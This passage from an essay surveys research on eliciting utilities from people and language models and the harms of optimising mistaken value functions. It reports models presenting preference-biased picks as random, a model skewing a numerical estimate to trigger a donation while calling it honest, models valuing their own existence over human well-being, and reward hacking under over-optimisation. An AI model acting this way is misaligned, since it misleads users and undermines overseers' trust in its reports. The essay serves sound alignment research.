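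Forecasts about the distant future, like utilities, cannot yet be checked against outcomes. Paleka and colleagues created 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve by 2028, and Andrews and Sarkar measured the coherence of forecasts about stock returns up to ten years ahead. Treating these results as evidence of accuracy assumes that the link between coherence and accuracy found for short-term questions also holds for long-term ones. The outcomes will eventually test that assumption. Utilities can be tested in a similar way if they are meant to predict what a person chooses next month. But if they are meant to measure the moral value of a charity's work or the true worth of a research paper, no outcome will ever show whether they were right.

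## Utilities elicited from language models

Researchers may ask a language model what it prefers or have it answer for a person, for example by estimating what a traveller would pay for a flight. The target utility is the model's own preferences in the first case, assuming it has any, and the traveller's in the second, where the model's answers can be coherent but wrong about her. In both cases, coherence is as easy to test as it was for forecasts.

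### Utility Engineering

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models about their own preferences among 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They described two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

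They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of an outcome as varying from one answer to the next. Each outcome x has a mean utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] ).

Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point z standard deviations above its mean. If x's mean utility is 1 higher than y's and both utilities have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x in 84 per cent of its answers, which is Φ(1).

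The gap between two utilities therefore depends on how often the model's answers conflict. If the model chose x over y every time, its answers would show that x ranks higher but not by how much. The zero and unit of the scale are also arbitrary, as they are for utilities from gambles.

Larger models gave more decisive answers with fewer cycles, and a single list of utilities fitted those answers better. A model answering at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. The rate fell below 1 per cent in the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in language models "in a meaningful sense", and warn that some are alarming, such as a model valuing its own existence above human well-being.

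The low cycle rate is good evidence that the answers aren't random, but weaker evidence that they express values, because answers that follow any fixed ordering, even one chosen at random, contain no cycles.

### Order, wording and mood

Some models tend to pick whichever option comes first. Asking each question in both orders stops this bias from favouring any outcome, but it also makes the bias look like indifference. If a model always answers "A", each outcome wins half the time, and the fitted utilities will be equal.

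Changing the order doesn't remove the effects of wording. In the shopping choices studied in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), the average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the prompt suggested buying for pleasure instead of for use. Calling the purchase a special treat had the largest effect, and paying with a gift card had the smallest. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that most models favoured equal splits when dividing money but shifted their choices when the prompt hid the social context.

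Prompting a model to feel an emotion can change its preferences while leaving them almost as coherent as before. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested models on von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and found that models complied more often when they could reason before answering. Qwen3, a small reasoning model, chose gambles over sure payments almost exactly when the gamble had the higher expected value. It almost never gambled when told to feel fear, and when told to feel anger it gambled even when the expected value was lower. Yet emotional prompts reduced its compliance with the axioms only modestly. As with the students whose prices followed their social security numbers, the model's answers were fairly coherent in each condition, so coherence can't show which set of answers to record as its utilities.

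Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, question whether the preferences are coherent. They took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and used a language model to write weaker and stronger versions of each, making seven versions in all. They compared every version with the same 30 statements, 20 times each. A stronger version should never win less often than a weaker one against the same statement. On average across 16 model configurations, only 59.5 per cent of the sets of seven met this condition. The share ranged from 10.1 per cent for a model trained just to predict text to 80.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning.

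When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the stronger one 97 per cent of the time. But a model might prefer A to B, prefer an improved A to A, and still prefer B to the improved A.

Ajayi and colleagues also found that coherence did not rise steadily with model size. Without reasoning, the smallest version of GPT-5.4 met the condition 25 per cent of the time, the middle one 54 per cent and the largest 41 per cent. Reasoning raised all three rates by 17 to 33 percentage points.

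The test is strict, since losing one extra trial out of 20 can make a set fail. It can also be too lenient, because a model that rejects all seven versions every time has a win rate that never falls, and so passes. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning passed most often, but it also had the smallest share of sets with a clear upward trend (58 per cent). Some of its passes may therefore come from comparisons so one-sided that strengthening the outcome made no difference.

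These results are compatible with the low cycle rates in *Utility Engineering*. Two outcomes picked at random from a list of 500 usually differ a lot, so a model can rank most such pairs consistently and still be inconsistent in comparisons between similar outcomes. Ajayi and colleagues could also predict most choices they had held back from the analysis, even for models that often failed the strict test. A utility function may therefore predict a model's new answers well even if the model's answers contain many small contradictions.

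### Offering models what they prefer

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model works harder for outcomes it ranks highly. They first elicited utilities from seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini. Each outcome was a political policy, saving some number of people of a given religion or nationality, or saving some number of animals of a given species. For each model and type of outcome, they fitted Thurstonian utilities to most of the model's choices and used them to predict the rest.

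The predictions were right 94.4 per cent of the time on average, and at least 88.9 per cent of the time for every model and type of outcome. The preferences passed transitivity checks, and saving more members of the same group almost always had a higher utility than saving fewer. But according to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the experiment, models valued people from sub-Saharan Africa much more than people from Western Europe, and atheists and Muslims much more than Christians.

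Zhou and Ackerman then gave the models four kinds of writing task: essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each model wrote one entry for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other language models judged which entry was better, without seeing which outcome the sponsor had offered to fund.

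The researchers collected 8,400 such pairs. They also tested whether other changes to the prompt affected writing quality. The table leaves out ties and gives 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Comparison | Share won by the first version | Essays | Grant abstracts | Incident reports | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% (48.7–53.6) | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% |
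| Request for effort against no request | 76.8% (71.8–81.8) | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% (57.1–65.7) | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% (35.7–45.3) | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% |

The high-ranked outcome made no reliable difference in any of the 28 model-task combinations, whereas asking for effort improved the work in 25. The models could therefore write better, and the judges could tell when they did.

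Zhou and Ackerman also checked whether the offers were too similar to matter. The entry for the high-ranked outcome won 49.6 per cent of the time in the tenth of pairs with the smallest difference in utility, and 57.3 per cent in the tenth with the largest. But the win rate didn't rise steadily in between, and the overall trend could easily be due to chance. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference either. The results are consistent with a small effect, but not with one close to the effect of simply asking.

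### Wrong utilities or weak incentives

The utilities accurately predicted which outcome a model would choose in other questions of the same kind, matching 94.4 per cent of the choices that the researchers hadn't used to fit them. They failed as a measure of how hard a model will work for an outcome, but the experiment doesn't show that the rankings are wrong as a record of what the models choose.

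People can also have preferences that don't affect their effort. A translator may strongly prefer that one charity rather than another receive her fee, yet work equally hard on every document. Her stated preference would still be sincere, and it would show if she had to choose where to send the money. Models may behave similarly if their training rewards good work regardless of who benefits.

The comparison is imperfect because the translator's preference could also affect which jobs she accepts, while the models couldn't choose their tasks. The models may also have treated the sponsor as fictional. They didn't ignore the sponsor's plans completely, since the harmful outcomes made their writing worse. But Zhou and Ackerman chose outcomes that training had probably taught all the models to avoid, so this effect may have come from a learned reluctance to help with harmful projects instead of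 from the models' rankings.

Zhou and Ackerman argue that apparently misaligned preferences are "not necessarily a safety concern", because they don't motivate models the way similar preferences might motivate an animal. Their argument is reasonable when applied to the quality of a model's writing. But they didn't test the most capable models, and a preference that doesn't affect how well a model writes could still affect which option it recommends.

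### Advice, refusals and random picks

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between pairs of 72 entities that might receive donations, and ranked the entities from the answers. In separate conversations, they asked the models which of two entities a user should give to. The ranking from this advice closely matched the ranking from the models' own preferences, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98.

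That result is less impressive than it looks, because the models chose between the same two entities in both questions. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences.

The refusals are better evidence because the rankings predicted a different kind of behaviour, one that the preference questions had not mentioned. All five models refused more often to give advice about entities they had ranked low, with rank correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.

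The models' preferences predicted their performance much less well. When correct answers on a reading test would win money for an entity, two models did better for entities they preferred, by less than one percentage point, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear difference. Slama and colleagues found no effect on harder tasks that involved using tools, but they tested only ten entities for each model on these tasks and could have missed a small effect.

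Preferences can also affect answers that are supposed to be neutral. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how much they liked various leisure activities, then asked them in a separate conversation to pick one of two at random for a user who couldn't decide. The GPT and Gemini models and some of the Claude models more often picked the activity they preferred, usually while presenting the choice as random. These models' stated preferences therefore predicted their choices even though the user had asked for a random pick.

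In another test by Betley and colleagues, a user asked how many spots all the world's giraffes have, and mentioned that an estimate of no more than 40 million would send money to a good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 first estimated 54 million, then lowered this to 36 million, while its summarised reasoning repeatedly described the answer as honest. This shows that a stated consequence can bias an answer. But they inferred the model's values from the bias, so the test does not check utilities elicited beforehand.

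They also report an exploratory experiment in which models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. This conflicts with a broad reading of Zhou and Ackerman's result. Perhaps models respond to who benefits when the benefit is part of the task, as in a transfer, but not when it is a prize attached to an unrelated essay. An experiment could test this by varying how closely the outcome is tied to the task.

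Even when a preference affects behaviour, its strength may change between settings. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers and used them to predict the last round of several games, where a player has no later moves to consider. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself would earn.

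### Answering for someone else

When a model answers for a person, its answers should match that person's preferences, whatever the model itself would choose. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models short descriptions of what a customer cared about and asked two kinds of question. Some asked for the most the customer would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. Others gave two items with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the customer indifferent between them.

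Suppose a model answers that a traveller would pay up to $300 for a flight priced at $220, and up to $420 for one priced at $360. She would gain $80 from buying the first flight and $60 from buying the second, so she would be indifferent between them if the second were $20 cheaper. If the model instead answers that she would be indifferent if the second cost $30 more, no single set of dollar values fits all three answers. A booking program would then choose the first flight if it used the model's first two answers, but the second flight if it used the third.

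This reasoning assumes that the utility of an offer is the value of the item minus its price, so it doesn't allow for a traveller on a tight budget, to whom each extra dollar spent matters more than the last. Ford and colleagues put no other constraints on the items' values. They wrote 300 questions, asked each model every question 15 times, and averaged the answers. They then looked for the dollar values that best fit all the averages.

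No model passed. Five failed for all nine combinations of customer description and item type, and Qwen 3.6 failed for four of them. The table shows the typical misfit (the root mean squared error) as a percentage of the average price, and the number of clear preference reversals between the two kinds of question.

| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Reversals, out of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
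| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 1 |

The misfit was 1.6 to 6.1 per cent for flights and apartments but 18.9 to 44.9 per cent for hotels. Part of this difference comes from the design. For each customer, the researchers fitted 19 flight values to 38 average answers, but only three hotel values to 23. The flight fit can therefore absorb about half of any random error, and the hotel fit only about an eighth. The absorbed error is undetectable, so a small misfit is weaker evidence of reliable answers for flights than for hotels. But the design can't explain most of the gap, because with equal random errors the hotel misfit would be only about 1.3 times as large as the flight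 misfit.

Qwen had the largest misfit for hotels but failed the fewest tests, probably because its answers varied more from one call to the next. Repeating each question more times would average out that variation, but it wouldn't help with a model that reliably gives one value when asked about an item alone and another when asked to compare two offers. Similarly, repetition wouldn't reconcile people's answers to probability-equivalence and certainty-equivalence questions.

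The reversals matter most to someone using a model to choose. They occurred in 2.1 to 12.5 per cent of the 48 comparisons, depending on the model. Ford and colleagues can't tell which answer was closer to what the customer wanted, because they wrote the descriptions themselves and had no real customer to ask.

For the same reason, they warn that even a model that passed "may still assign values that a person would not endorse". For example, a model could ignore the description of the traveler and value every flight at its usual market price. Its answers would fit a single set of dollar values perfectly, but those values would be the same for a student with a free week and a surgeon who has to be home by six.

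Comparing a model with people gives some idea of its accuracy, but the comparison needs care. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's did.

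A model can achieve this without knowing anything about the individual. If 70 per cent of people prefer one life, a model that always picks the more popular life will agree with a randomly chosen person 70 per cent of the time, while two randomly chosen people will agree only 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The result suggests that GPT-5.4 knows what Americans tend to want, which is useful for setting public policy, but it doesn't show that the model could choose well for someone in the other 30 per cent.

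### Training for coherence without labels

Training usually requires labelled examples or human feedback, but a computer can find contradictions in a model's answers without either. In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Isaiah Andrews proposes using such contradictions to evaluate and train models. The computer would generate choice problems, collect the model's answers and calculate a penalty for contradictions, and training would reduce the penalty towards zero.

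For probabilities, the penalty is the largest profit that a Dutch book could guarantee per dollar bet. For preferences, Andrews uses a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat about how people spend a budget. Suppose a shopper with $10 buys four apples and two oranges when apples cost $2 and oranges $1. When the prices are swapped, she buys two apples and four oranges. Each time, she could have bought the other basket for $8, so her choices imply that she prefers each basket to the other. Her penalty is 0.2, because the contradiction would disappear if we ignored any basket that cost more than 80 per cent of what she spent.

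Afriat's theorem states that a set of such purchases fits some utility function if and only if it contains no contradictions of this kind. A third penalty, based on a theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, tests whether a model's investments all fit one set of probabilities and one utility function. This could detect a model that has coherent probabilities and coherent preferences but doesn't use those probabilities when it chooses.

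Driving these penalties to zero would be useful because a model would no longer give contradictory answers to the same problem worded differently. Andrews would include several descriptions of each problem and count any contradictions between them. A similar penalty based on Ford and colleagues' test could make a model's prices agree with its comparisons. Researchers eliciting its utilities would then have a single function to find, at least for the kinds of problem used in training.

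But training of this kind can't determine which function that is. A model that spends every budget entirely on apples has a penalty of zero, and so does one that spends it entirely on oranges, but only the second is useful to a customer who likes oranges. Andrews writes that a coherent model's probabilities and utilities "could be arbitrary", and he intends the penalties to supplement human feedback and calibration. In a 2023 study that he cites, GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models, already scored above 0.997 out of 1 on Afriat's measure and was more consistent than human subjects. The problems were simple, with only two goods, but the score shows that a model needs to know little about good spending to spend consistently.

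Training for coherence may still improve accuracy when the target is coherent. Andrews cites a 2026 study by Victor Aguiar and Nail Kashaev, who trained a forecasting model on invented purchases that obeyed Afriat's condition and found that it predicted real consumers' choices much better. Shoppers are mostly consistent, so the condition gave the model accurate information about them. Such training would presumably help less with the coffee drinker whose preferences are circular. Yuan and colleagues' forecasting model was about equally accurate with and without a reward for consistency.

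Such training would also make the tests less informative, as it did for Baron's respondents, because it could remove a model's contradictions without correcting the mistakes that caused them. Researchers could leave some kinds of question out of training to see whether the coherence carries over to them. They would still have to ask the customer to find out whether the values are right.

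## What happens when a coherent but mistaken utility function is optimised

A mistaken utility function does no harm until someone uses it to make decisions. Optimising the function means choosing whichever available option it ranks highest, as a grant-maker might do with a list of projects. There are four reasons to expect a mistake to do more harm if the function is coherent:

- A single function ranks every option, including many that nobody asked the respondent about.
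- Answers that pass the tests give no warning, so nobody looks for the mistake.
- The same mistake pushes every decision in the same direction, so the losses add up.
- People may trust a coherent function more and let it decide more.

But other people can use money pumps to exploit a system with incoherent values, and the system still has to resolve the contradictions when it acts, perhaps badly. Making values coherent can also improve them by reducing random error.

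### One D or forty As

Nora, who reports the square root of every true ratio, values D at 31.6 times A, although D is worth 1,000 times as much as A. Suppose that a foundation uses her values to choose between one D and forty As, and that forty As are worth forty times as much as one. It compares 31.6 with 40, chooses the As, and gets 40 units of value instead of 1,000, a loss of 96 per cent.

Omar's answers failed the consistency check, and the repair set D's value at about 173 times A's. A foundation using his repaired values would correctly take D, but it would choose wrongly if the alternative were anywhere from 174 to 999 As. With Nora's values, it would choose wrongly anywhere from 32 to 999.

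Omar's incoherence alone didn't protect the foundation, because without a repair the decision depended on which of his answers it used. In a direct comparison, he said D was worth 30 times as much as A, so a foundation that relied on that answer would have taken the As too. One that multiplied his other ratios would have valued D at 1,000 and taken it.

Nora also made larger errors than Omar, so the comparison is biased against coherence. A fairer comparison uses three items worth 1, 10 and 100. One respondent says that the second is worth 100 times the first, the third 100 times the second, and the third only 10 times the first. All three answers are wrong by a factor of ten, but the geometric means of the rows of the comparison matrix recover the true ratios exactly. For the same three comparisons, another respondent answers 1.96, 1.96 and 3.85. Her answers are consistent and have the same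 total squared error in logarithms, but they make the third item worth 3.85 times the first instead of 100 times.

I chose these two cases as extremes. With random errors and three items, repair would remove only a third of the squared error on average. But the two cases show that errors of equal size can have very different effects, and that the incoherent respondent has an advantage only if someone repairs her answers.

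### From small gambles to large ones

Nobody asked Nora about forty As. A utility function is useful because it covers such cases, but it can also carry a mistake far beyond the original answers. The calibration theorem, which the economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000, is an example.

Suppose a woman would turn down a coin flip that loses her $100 or wins her $110, however rich she was. A researcher assumes that she maximises expected utility, that her utility depends on her total wealth, and that each extra dollar adds no more utility than the last. The researcher must then conclude that she would also turn down a coin flip that loses her $1,000 or wins her any amount, however large.

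To see why, let r be the utility of the last $100 she owns. She refuses the bet, so the next $110 can add at most r. If she had that $110, she would refuse again, so the following $110 can add no more than the $100 just below it, which is at most 10/11 of r. Every further $110 adds at most 10/11 of the previous limit. However much she wins, she therefore gains at most

r × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 11r.

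Losing $200 lowers her utility by at least 2r, and losing another $200 lowers it by at least 2.2r. This minimum grows by 10 per cent with each further $200, so losing $1,000 lowers her utility by at least 12.2r, which is more than any prize can make up for.

Most people who dislike the small bet would happily take the large one. According to Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, Cox and Sadiraj replied to Rabin that the problem affects utility functions for wealth but not those for income. Loss aversion is another possible explanation for refusing the small bet and taking the large one. If the woman gives each dollar lost the same weight as 2.25 dollars gained, she will refuse to risk $100 for $110 but will risk $1,000 for $3,000. In that case, her answers about small bets were accurate, but the researcher fitted them with the wrong kind of function.

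A single question about a large bet would have revealed this, but more questions about small bets wouldn't have, because her refusals agree with one another. It is dangerous that the function ranks everything, but this also means it makes predictions that a researcher can test before relying on them. Incoherent answers pose the same danger once a researcher has repaired them, because they then produce a function that ranks everything too.

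### The optimiser's curse

Random errors, like systematic ones, can accumulate over many decisions, because choosing the highest estimate favours options whose errors happen to be positive. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the chosen option therefore tends to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is right on average.

Suppose all the options are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ. The table shows how far, on average, the highest estimate exceeds the true value.

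| Number of options | Average overestimate of the chosen option |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ |
| 3 | 0.85σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ |

The optimiser's curse weakens when the options' true values differ. With three options one standard deviation apart, the best option has the highest estimate 73 per cent of the time, and the average overestimate is 0.54σ. The original paper gave 0.22σ, but Smith and Winkler corrected the figure in 2007 after finding an error in their simulation.

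If all the options are equally good, the curse makes the decision-maker too optimistic but doesn't make her choice worse. It can make her choice worse when she knows more about some options than others. Suppose a foundation can fund either a well-studied project worth 10 or one of 100 speculative projects, each worth 9, whose estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate for a speculative project will be about 11.5, so the foundation will usually choose that project and get 1 less than the well-studied project would have provided.

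The foundation's list has one number per project, so it passes every test of transitivity and multiplicative consistency. Its errors are independent, yet they still bias the decision towards speculative projects.

Errors shared by all options can do less harm than independent ones. Smith and Winkler imagine two equally good options, each equally likely to be overestimated or underestimated by the same amount. If the errors are independent, the decision-maker has a 75 per cent chance of choosing an overestimated option. If the errors are always the same, the chance is 50 per cent and the average overestimate is zero. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes a similar point about an error that adds the same constant to every option's score. Such an error leaves the ranking unchanged, so optimisation can't make the result worse.

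Repeated mistakes therefore do not always accumulate. Nora's mistakes accumulate because her error depends on the item. She undervalues the best items most, so a foundation that repeatedly used her values to choose between one excellent item and many mediocre ones would keep making the same mistake.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. If true values vary around a known average with variance τ², and estimation errors have variance σ², the best correction multiplies an estimate's distance from that average by τ²/(τ² + σ²). Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, asks where the probabilities for this calculation would come from. A consistency check can help to estimate σ if errors are random, but it can't show how much the true values vary.

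### Values that leave something out

An optimiser can do more serious damage when its utility function omits something valuable. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a robot whose utility function covers only some of the things its designer cares about. Resources are limited, so more of one good thing eventually means less of another.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its true value is the sum of ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of these four quantities can't add up to more than 100. The designers tell the optimiser to maximise only revenue and engagement, because these are easier to measure. If we suppose that no quantity can fall below zero, the website might develop like this:

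| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Measured value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| After using spare resources | 3.7 | 3.7 | 6 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Best balance | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The measured value rises throughout, while the true value rises at first and then falls below where it started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process converges, everything the function omits ends at its lowest possible level. If something omitted were still above that level, the robot could give up a little more of it to gain something the function includes. Under further conditions, the loss of true value can be arbitrarily large if something omitted can fall far enough.

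In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that these conditions don't correctly identify when optimisation causes harm. The floor may not be low enough for optimisation to do any harm. If the website had started with 1 of everything, optimisation would have raised its true value from 4 to 14.1. The conditions also exclude cases where there is a limit to how bad things can get, even though optimisation can cause harm there too. Neth proposes a simpler condition: some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Optimising the incomplete function will then eventually leave us worse off than doing nothing.

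Including everything that matters isn't enough either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that controls two railway switches.

| Switch settings | Human value | System's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

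The system's values are perfectly transitive and right about three of the four outcomes, but it will choose the fourth, which it misjudges. Cross and colleagues prove that if people consider no outcome perfect, one wrong value is enough for disaster, however many outcomes there are. With a million outcomes, a function could be right about 999,999 and still lead an optimiser to the worst. They caution that the proof shows only that such functions exist, not that training is likely to produce one.

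Optimisation also tends to expose mistakes that ordinary use would rarely reveal. In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a language model gives one of three answers to a question. Two are 90 and 60 per cent acceptable, and each appears 49 per cent of the time. The third is only 40 per cent acceptable and appears 2 per cent of the time, but the scoring function ranks it highest. Strong enough optimisation makes the model give the third answer almost every time, so average acceptability falls from 74 per cent to 40 per cent.

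Incoherence might limit the harm from a mistaken utility function by making a system less effective, but a system with a few contradictions in its values could still pursue most of them very effectively. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a capable enough system pursuing a fixed and imperfect objective will cause a catastrophe, whereas random behaviour is safe. The proof compares capable optimisers with random behaviour, so it doesn't establish whether incoherent values are safer than coherent ones.

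They also prove that limiting a system's capabilities by the right amount can make it both safe and useful. Cross and colleagues favour quantilisers, which choose at random from a top fraction of the options instead of always taking the highest. Among 1,000 equally good options, a random pick from the top tenth has an estimate about 1.75σ too high on average, compared with 3.24σ for the top option. If the options differ in true value, the quantiliser also gives up some of the benefit of finding the best one.

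### Over-optimised reward models

Developers often train language models with a reward model, which scores each answer. They usually fit the reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers, so it is an elicited utility function. As *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) explains, a model that scores each answer with a single number assumes transitivity, even if the choices it was fitted to contain cycles.

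In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton tested what happens when a language model is trained more and more heavily to score highly on such a function. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people, so they could always measure the true score. They trained other reward models on the gold model's labels, then optimised the language model against those. The true score rose at first, then levelled off or fell as optimisation continued.

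Later studies have found the same pattern in newer systems. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports on training with rubrics, or lists of criteria for a good answer. In a medical test, the true score peaked at 31.2 per cent after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the score used in training kept rising to 72 per cent. In a science test, the true score fell 22 percentage points from its peak. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, finds the pattern across training methods and model sizes. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before.

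Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their mathematical model, the true improvement can't exceed

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the answers' true scores, K measures how far optimisation has moved the system from its original behaviour, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this limit, and may do harm.

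They tested the effect of M, the number of training comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller reward models. M ranged from 600 to 300,000. The best true score grew roughly with √log M, although log M fitted about equally well for the smallest reward model. If the improvement were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase it by only 40 per cent.

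In some runs, Aouad and colleagues added random errors that reversed about a third of the 300,000 choices. The best true score still grew in much the same way, though less regularly. In their theory too, random errors reduce the improvement but don't change how it grows with the data, because each answer's score combines many comparisons.

### When contradictions are worth removing

The data used to train reward models contain many contradictions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined two datasets for pairs of similar items rated by the same person. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20 per cent of pairs in one dataset and 36 per cent in the other.

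Removing contradictions can produce better models. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, found preference cycles in 5 to 9 per cent of cases when language models judged sets of four answers. Their method puts the answers in an order that agrees with most of the comparisons and discards the rest. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on the remaining comparisons scored 52.9 on Arena-Hard, a test of general helpfulness, compared with 49.1 before training and 48.4 when trained with ordinary pairwise rewards.

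This is good evidence that contradictory feedback can do harm and that repairing it can help. But a simpler method that turns the comparisons into Elo ratings scored 52.0, which is within the margin of error, so much of the benefit may come from combining the comparisons sensibly rather than from deleting any. Liu and colleagues also point out that systematic errors, such as always preferring longer answers, don't produce cycles. Their method would leave such a preference in place and might strengthen it by discarding the few comparisons in which a shorter answer won.

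Researchers can also train the reward model to be more consistent. In *reWordBench* (2025), reward models trained to give paraphrases similar scores led to better answers, which won up to 59 per cent of comparisons with those from ordinary reward models. Two paraphrases should get the same score, so any difference is a mistake, but people can contradict each other without either being mistaken. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that under mild assumptions, cycles in a group's preferences become almost certain as the number of possible answers grows. No reward model can represent such preferences, so making them coherent means overruling a majority on at least one pair of answers.

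None of these studies compares coherent and incoherent errors of equal size. Researchers could test this by giving one reward model a consistent bias and another random errors with the same total squared error, then optimising equally hard against both. The algebra suggests that the consistent bias would usually do more harm, since combining many comparisons removes most of the random error. But this could depend on the bias, since one that raised every score equally would do no harm.

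### Warnings and trust

Omar's contradiction was useful because it gave the foundation a reason to recheck his answers, while Nora's answers gave it no reason to recheck hers. But a warning helps only if someone acts on it, and many warnings concern errors too small to affect a decision. A foundation choosing between one D and five As would choose correctly using either person's values, so investigating Omar's contradiction would waste time.

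None of the studies discussed so far tested whether coherence makes people trust a utility function more. However, some common procedures treat coherence as a reason for trust. Analysts who apply Saaty's limit would use Nora's table as it stands, and some researchers give coherent forecasters more weight.

Neth argues that we shouldn't feel safer on learning that an AI system obeys the axioms of expected utility theory. The system would be maximising some utility function, but it could be one on which killing everyone is best. This is a good argument against trusting coherence, but it doesn't show that people do trust it. If they already knew that coherent values can be wrong, misplaced trust would not be a reason to expect more harm.

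### Every utility function that fits the answers

One way to guard against a mistaken utility function is preference robust optimisation, in which a researcher considers every function that fits the answers and chooses the option with the best worst case across them. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, describe how researchers narrow the set of functions by assuming, for instance, that more money is always better and that people are averse to risk.

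Suppose a man prefers $40 for certain to a 50 per cent chance of $100. If $0 has a utility of 0 and $100 has a utility of 1, then $40 must have a utility of at least 0.5. If each extra dollar adds no more utility than the last, $30 must have at least three quarters of the utility of $40, or 0.375. So $30 for certain is better than a 35 per cent chance of $100 on every function that fits his answer and this assumption. A 40 per cent chance is better on some of these functions and worse on others, and the cautious rule takes the gamble because its utility of 0.40 is more than 0.375, the lowest utility $30 can have.

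The method usually assumes that the answers are consistent. If they contradict each other, there may be no function that fits them all, and Chen and Liu cite evidence that people's choices between gambles are only about 75 to 85 per cent consistent. Chen and Liu therefore treat contradictions as random errors and estimate the most likely function. This accounts for random errors but not for a systematic bias.

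The man may have such a bias. If he gives a 50 per cent chance a weight of only 0.42, as Tversky and Kahneman's estimates suggest, he will prefer the $40 as long as its utility is above 0.42. Suppose it is really 0.44. The utility of $30 could then be as low as 0.33, in which case the 35 per cent chance of $100 would be better than $30. Every function in the researcher's set is wrong about the $40, so an option can score highest on all of them and still be the wrong choice. Neth makes the same point about using several incomplete measures of value at once, since they may all leave out the same thing.

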